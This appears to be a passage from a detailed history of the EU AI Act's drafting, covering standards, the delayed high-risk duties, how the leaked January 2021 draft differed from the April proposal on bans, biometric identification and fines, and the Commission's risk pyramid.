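Critics had a more basic objection, which Smuha and Yeung made by comparing public-service AI with toys. Suppose that hiring software ranks women slightly below equally qualified men. The proposal required suitable data and an appropriate level of accuracy, but somebody still had to decide how large a gap was tolerable and how to measure it. Under the NLF, much of that work goes to standards bodies, which are private associations. Safety standards also contain value judgements, but engineers can at least count accidents, and there is no comparable way to settle what counts as fair treatment of job applicants. Monica's *Regulating AI and the key-role of standard in the co-regulation of ICT* describes standards as a form of co-regulation, in which public authorities share rule-making with private bodies, and examines its legal limits.

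The drafters could point out that standards were voluntary, and that the Commission both requested them and decided whether to publish them. Laws against discrimination still applied, so an employer could not defend an unlawful decision just by citing a CE mark. The Commission said the proposal would protect people "without creating new rights", because the rights already existed and the difficulty was enforcing them against opaque software.

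This is a reasonable defence for medical devices, where a notified body examines the product and can question how the manufacturer has applied a standard. It is weaker for hiring software, because the provider checks its own work and the law presumes that it complies if it has followed the standard. A poor choice in the standard could therefore go unnoticed until a rejected applicant complained, and the proposal gave applicants no right to complain to the authorities. Parliament and the Council added that right, along with a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Both rights help people after the harm has happened, so the standards bodies keep much the same influence over what providers do beforehand.

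### The missing standards

In 2021 the European Commission assumed that a large set of harmonised standards could be ready "within 3-4 years", between spring 2024 and spring 2025. It expected the legislative process and transition period to take about as long, so the standards would be ready at about the time companies' duties took effect.

Both took longer than that, and the standards were later still. In the 2024 Act, Parliament and the Council set August 2026 as the start of the duties for Annex III uses and August 2027 for products. In November 2025, the Commission was still waiting for enough standards, so it proposed an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that would tie the start of the duties to their availability. According to the European Commission, the duties for Annex III uses would begin six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later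 than 2 December 2027. Officials defended this "flexible mechanism" to national governments in the Commission's slides, *AI Omnibus* (2025).

Some of the delay was predictable. Standards bodies could hardly finish the detail while legislators were still changing the requirements, so some of the work DG CONNECT had expected to run alongside the negotiations had to wait for them. This was a bigger problem under the product-safety model than it would have been under a more detailed law, because without standards a company has broad requirements to meet and no presumption that it has met them.

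The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have begun. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

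## The banned uses, the leaked draft and the published pyramid, January to April 2021

The White Paper of February 2020 had no category of banned uses. A leaked earlier version contained a moratorium on facial recognition in public places, lasting three to five years according to Science|Business' *EU considers sweeping new AI rules, with fines if companies don't comply* (2021), but the Commission deleted it before publication. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, call the deletion controversial. They add that the expert group had dropped the phrase "red lines" from its recommendations, under pressure from industry according to its members. The January 2021 draft contained four bans, and the April proposal contained a different set of four.

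### What people wanted banned

The consultation produced no majority view on remote biometric identification for the drafters to follow. According to the European Commission, 28% of respondents wanted a general ban in public spaces, and 29.2% wanted a specific EU guideline or law before anyone used the technology there. Another 15% would have allowed it in certain cases under conditions, 4.5% wanted extra requirements, and 6.2% thought no new rules were needed. Support for a ban was much higher among citizens, at 55.4%. Civil society organisations preferred specific rules (36.2%) to a ban (29.5%), and businesses most often said they had no opinion.

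In the preamble to the January draft, officials wrote that "a large majority" favoured a ban, specific rules or other limits. The claim is accurate, at about 77%, but that majority combines people who wanted to stop the technology with people who would have allowed it with safeguards.

In January 2021 the digital-rights network EDRi and more than 60 other organisations sent the Commission an open letter asking it to ban social scoring, predictive policing, individual risk assessments in criminal law, and the use of AI in border control and in allocating social security benefits. In March, 116 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission about similar risks, according to *Leaked Commission's plan on artificial intelligence*, an article on the website of the Czech member Marcel Kolaja.

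DG CONNECT accepted the request on social scoring. It argued that general trustworthiness scores would restrict people's rights and conflict with equal treatment, and noted that the expert group and Parliament had also asked for a ban. It justified a ban on manipulation by pointing to algorithms' growing power to influence people's choices without their noticing, and cited recommendations from the Council of Europe and UNICEF.

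It rejected the other requests for these reasons:

- **Policing, benefits and borders.** The high-risk requirements would make these systems transparent, accurate, non-discriminatory and subject to human oversight. Public authorities could then use them to distribute scarce resources, and perhaps to reduce bias in decisions by human officials.
- **Micro-targeting of voters and consumers.** As with elections on the high-risk list, DG CONNECT left this largely to the proposed Digital Services Act, and to existing data protection and consumer law.
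- **All biometric identification in public.** A total ban would stop the police from using it in narrow cases, such as an imminent terrorist threat.

The European Commission's examples fit these distinctions badly. It cited SyRI, a Dutch government system that predicted who might commit benefit or tax fraud, as a European case of harmful scoring. A court stopped SyRI in 2020 on human-rights grounds. But SyRI was a tool for public authorities in the field where DG CONNECT thought safeguards would be enough. It is probably better seen as an example of a high-risk system, which is how kolaja.eu treats it.

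### The January draft

On 13 April 2021, eight days before the Commission adopted the proposal, Bloomberg's *EU Poised to Set AI Rules That Would Ban Surveillance, Scoring* (2021) described a draft of it and credited Politico with the earlier report, Heikkilä's *EU eyes strict rules for artificial intelligence* (2021). An EU spokesman declined to comment. Tech Monitor reported that the draft dated from January, so it was about three months old when outsiders first read it.

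The French legal website hervecausse.info reproduces the text as *Proposition de Reglement UE du 21 avril 2021* (2021). Despite the date in the title, this is the leaked draft, and its wording matches the passages that journalists quoted. It is clearly unfinished. Officials had left square brackets around the fines and several choices they had not yet made, along with a note to themselves to check the preamble once they had settled the articles.

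Allen & Overy's *A proposal for the Regulation of AI offers the first structured approach* (2021) found that the published proposal "differs substantially" from the leak. These are the main differences in the bans and fines:

| | January draft | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Using interface design to make people act, decide or form an opinion to their detriment | Only subliminal techniques meant to distort behaviour, and likely to cause physical or psychological harm |
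| Exploiting vulnerabilities | Targeting any vulnerability or special circumstance, to the person's detriment | Only vulnerabilities due to age or disability, with the same harm condition |
| Indiscriminate surveillance | Banned | No ban |
| Social scoring | Banned for everyone | Banned for public authorities and anyone acting for them |
| General public-security exemption | Applied to every ban except social scoring | None |
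| Biometric identification in public | Allowed with authorisation | Live use by police banned, with three exceptions |
| Highest fine | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | €30 million or 6% |

If a travel website hides the option to decline insurance, customers may buy cover they do not want. This could have been illegal manipulation under the January draft, because the page's design leads people to a decision that costs them money. The ban in the April proposal does not cover it, because the page is visible and the loss is financial. The Commission said in the explanatory memorandum introducing the proposal that data protection, consumer and digital-services law could cover other manipulation of adults.

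The January wording was also vague. Daniel Leufer of the rights group Access Now asked in Tech Monitor how anyone would determine what was to a person's detriment, and to other readers the ban on exploitation seemed to describe Facebook's feed or Amazon's recommendations. The drafters clarified the bans by narrowing them considerably.

Removing the public-security exemption had the opposite effect. The exemption would have let governments manipulate people, exploit their vulnerabilities or keep everyone under surveillance if a law authorised it and contained safeguards. EDRi's Sarah Chander said such bans were "not really bans". Science|Business reported the exemption as if it also applied to social scoring, but the article in the draft lists only the other three practices.

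### Biometric identification

The January draft would have required anyone using remote biometric identification in a public place to get permission from a data protection authority. Applicants would have had to submit an impact assessment with evidence of the system's accuracy for different groups of people. The authority would then have published a summary, taken comments for at least 15 working days, informed two EU boards and published its decision. Officials were also considering whether to limit each use to serious crime and terrorism, to six hours a day and to 30% of a local area.

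In the proposal, they replaced this with a ban on live identification by police in public places, subject to three exceptions. *Facial Recognition* (2021), a workshop handout that reproduces the relevant provisions, lists them as follows:

- searching for particular victims of crime, including missing children
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying suspects in any of 32 kinds of crime, if the maximum sentence is at least three years

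A court or an independent administrative authority would have to authorise each use, although in an emergency the police could start before requesting authorisation. National governments could choose to allow none of the exceptions. The list of crimes comes from the European arrest warrant and includes murder and terrorism, but also fraud and the forgery of documents. The Commission accepted in the preamble that live identification would be necessary for some of these crimes far more often than for others.

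The new rules were stricter for live police use and looser for nearly everything else. Under the January draft, a shop would have needed prior authorisation to scan customers' faces, if the drafters had allowed such a use at all. Under the proposal, neither the shop nor police searching recorded footage needed prior authorisation, though their systems were still high-risk and subject to data protection law.

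### The high-risk list and the fines

DG CONNECT changed the high-risk list less than the bans. In January it planned outside checks for biometric identification and for AI that controls essential infrastructure, such as electricity networks. By April it required them only for biometric identification. In both versions, a provider could avoid the checks by following harmonised standards. The January text did not yet include the exemption for small companies that build their own credit-scoring tools, or the eight areas that later limited what the Commission could add to the list.

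Wolters Kluwer's labour-law post *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI* (2021) points out that the drafters extended the entry on employment to self-employed and platform workers, but deleted a clause that let people overseeing a system disregard it "without any reason to fear negative consequences". Without that clause, a recruiter who overruled the software's ranking would have had less protection from an employer who preferred the ranking.

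On 20 April a second leak revealed the higher fines. *EU set to ratchet up AI fines to 6% of turnover* (Foo, 2021) described a revised draft that the French news site Contexte had reported first. The draft also contained exceptions for missing children, criminals and terrorist attacks, so the main decisions on biometric identification had been made by the day before adoption.

The drafters raised the maximum fine and changed what each level of fine covered. In January the 4% maximum covered banned practices, false information given to the bodies that check AI systems, and refusal to cooperate with authorities. National governments would have set the penalties for breaking the high-risk requirements. *What you need to know about proposed EU rules for trustworthy AI* (Hodge, 2021) reports that the proposal's 6% maximum covered banned practices and breaches of the data requirements, with a lower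 tier of €20 million or 4%. The maximum for false information fell to 2%. *Big tech firms to face 6% fines if breach new EU content rules* (Reuters, 2020) reported that the draft Digital Services Act already had a 6% maximum in December 2020. The drafters may have copied it, but the matching figure is the only evidence. In the 2024 Act the maximum is €35 million or 7%.

### Who made the changes

The published texts show what changed and roughly when, but not who asked for the changes. The NGOs and the members of Parliament had applied pressure before April, and the Board had demanded reasons for the bans. Other Commission departments had a chance to object during the interservice consultation. Any of them could have influenced the result.

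In the impact assessment, DG CONNECT describes the narrower ban on manipulation, limits the social-scoring ban to public authorities and omits indiscriminate surveillance. But it still has data protection authorities authorise biometric identification, as in the January draft. The drafters therefore probably narrowed the bans while revising the assessment early in 2021, and gave the authorisations to courts and other independent authorities later. If so, the reaction to the leak came too late to cause the narrowing. This sequence is an inference, however, because DG CONNECT could have edited the assessment until 21 April.

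Virginia Dignum, a professor of AI at Umeå University, suggested to Tech Monitor that people leak drafts to gauge reactions. That may well be true in general, but a three-month-old text would have been a poor way to test reactions to the current plan.

### Objections to the bans, and later additions

In a talk in May 2021, Gabriele Mazzini illustrated the bans on manipulation and exploitation with two examples. In one, an inaudible sound played in truck cabs pushes drivers to drive longer than is safe, and AI finds the most effective frequency. In the other, a talking doll encourages a child to attempt increasingly dangerous challenges. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought the examples bordered "on the fantastical" and expected the bans to have little practical effect.

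Their main objection is to the harm condition. Harm from manipulation often accumulates without any single event serious enough to prove a breach. The ban also required an intention to distort behaviour, which few sellers would admit to. A seller could also offer a general-purpose system and leave the customer to configure it. The existing directive on unfair commercial practices already covered much of the commercial manipulation that the ban addressed. The proposal also covered decisions unrelated to buying, but this added little because of the harm condition.

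They saw no clear reason to exempt private companies from the ban on social scoring, since losing access to transport or telecommunications can harm a person as much as losing a public service. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which represent the EU's data protection authorities, agreed in their joint opinion of June 2021. They wanted a ban on all social scoring and on any automated recognition of people in public spaces, whether by face, gait or voice. They also wanted to ban most emotion recognition, which the proposal generally allowed as long as people were told about it.

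The drafters had answers to some of this. They had left other kinds of manipulation to other laws, and they thought police needed facial recognition in emergencies. Their reason for exempting scoring by private actors is harder to find. By November 2021 the Council of the EU (2021) had extended the ban to them in a compromise text, and the 2024 Act kept the extension.

Parliament and the Council also replaced "physical or psychological harm" with "significant harm", which can include financial loss, and added deceptive techniques to subliminal ones. They reduced the list of crimes that can justify live facial recognition from 32 to 16, and raised the minimum for the maximum sentence to four years. They then added four bans:

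- predicting whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases
- recognising emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer characteristics such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation

The ban on crime prediction partly reverses DG CONNECT's decision on policing. Predictions about places are still legal, as are assessments that support a human judgement based on facts about a crime. AI for allocating benefits and controlling borders stayed on the high-risk list, and voter micro-targeting was not banned.

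The newest ban covers "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The 2026 amendment that postponed the high-risk duties also added this ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, as the Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. In 2021 the drafters had treated deepfakes as a problem of deception, so they required people who made them to disclose that the content was artificial, but disclosure does very little for the person depicted.

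### The pyramid

The Commission explained the proposal with a pyramid of risk. In his slides for national governments, Gross showed four levels:

| Level | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring | Banned |
| High risk | Recruitment, medical devices | Allowed if the system meets the requirements and passes a check before sale |
| "Transparency" risk | Bots that could pass for people | Allowed if people receive certain information |
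| Minimal or no risk | No example given | No restrictions |

The explanatory memorandum has only three levels: unacceptable, high, and low or minimal. Both versions resemble a scheme published in October 2019 by Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which the federal government had set up as an advisory body the year before. Clifford Chance (2019) describes the scheme as a "five-tier criticality pyramid". According to a summary by Germany's federal data protection commissioner, BfDI, it ran from systems that needed no special controls to systems that governments should ban wholly or partly. Fortune (2019) reported that the German body also wanted EU-wide rules based on its recommendations. The European Commission knew of the scheme, because its White Paper mentioned the five levels. The scheme therefore probably had some influence, although matching rules to risk was already common in EU law.

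The pyramid wrongly implies that each system belongs on only one level. A chatbot that interviews job applicants and rejects some of them, for example, has to follow two sets of rules. It is high-risk because it filters applications, so the requirements and checks for hiring software apply to it. Because it also talks to people, the provider must design it to tell applicants that they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. The drafters intended this overlap, and wrote in the January draft that the disclosure duties applied whether or not a system was high-risk.

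Gasiola proposed a replacement for the pyramid in a 2025 paper, *Rebuilding the pyramid*. He removes the transparency duties from the levels of risk and treats them as a parallel set of rules. He also adds a level called "non-high risk" for the systems that Article 6(3) exempts, because the 2024 Act has separate rules for them. His diagram is a series of yes-or-no questions that places each system in exactly one level.

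His diagram also separates two reasons a practice might escape a ban. Either the practice is dangerous but another interest outweighs the danger, as when police scan a crowd for a missing child, or it does not pose an excessive risk. The diagram is more accurate than the pyramid and probably more useful to a company's lawyers, though it is harder to remember.

Neither diagram provides a way to measure risk. In January 2021 the drafters were considering a clause that would have required the Commission to define degrees of severity and probability and specify which combinations counted as high risk, but they left it out of the proposal. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) found no specific method for calculating risk in the impact assessment or in the Commission's recent guidelines.
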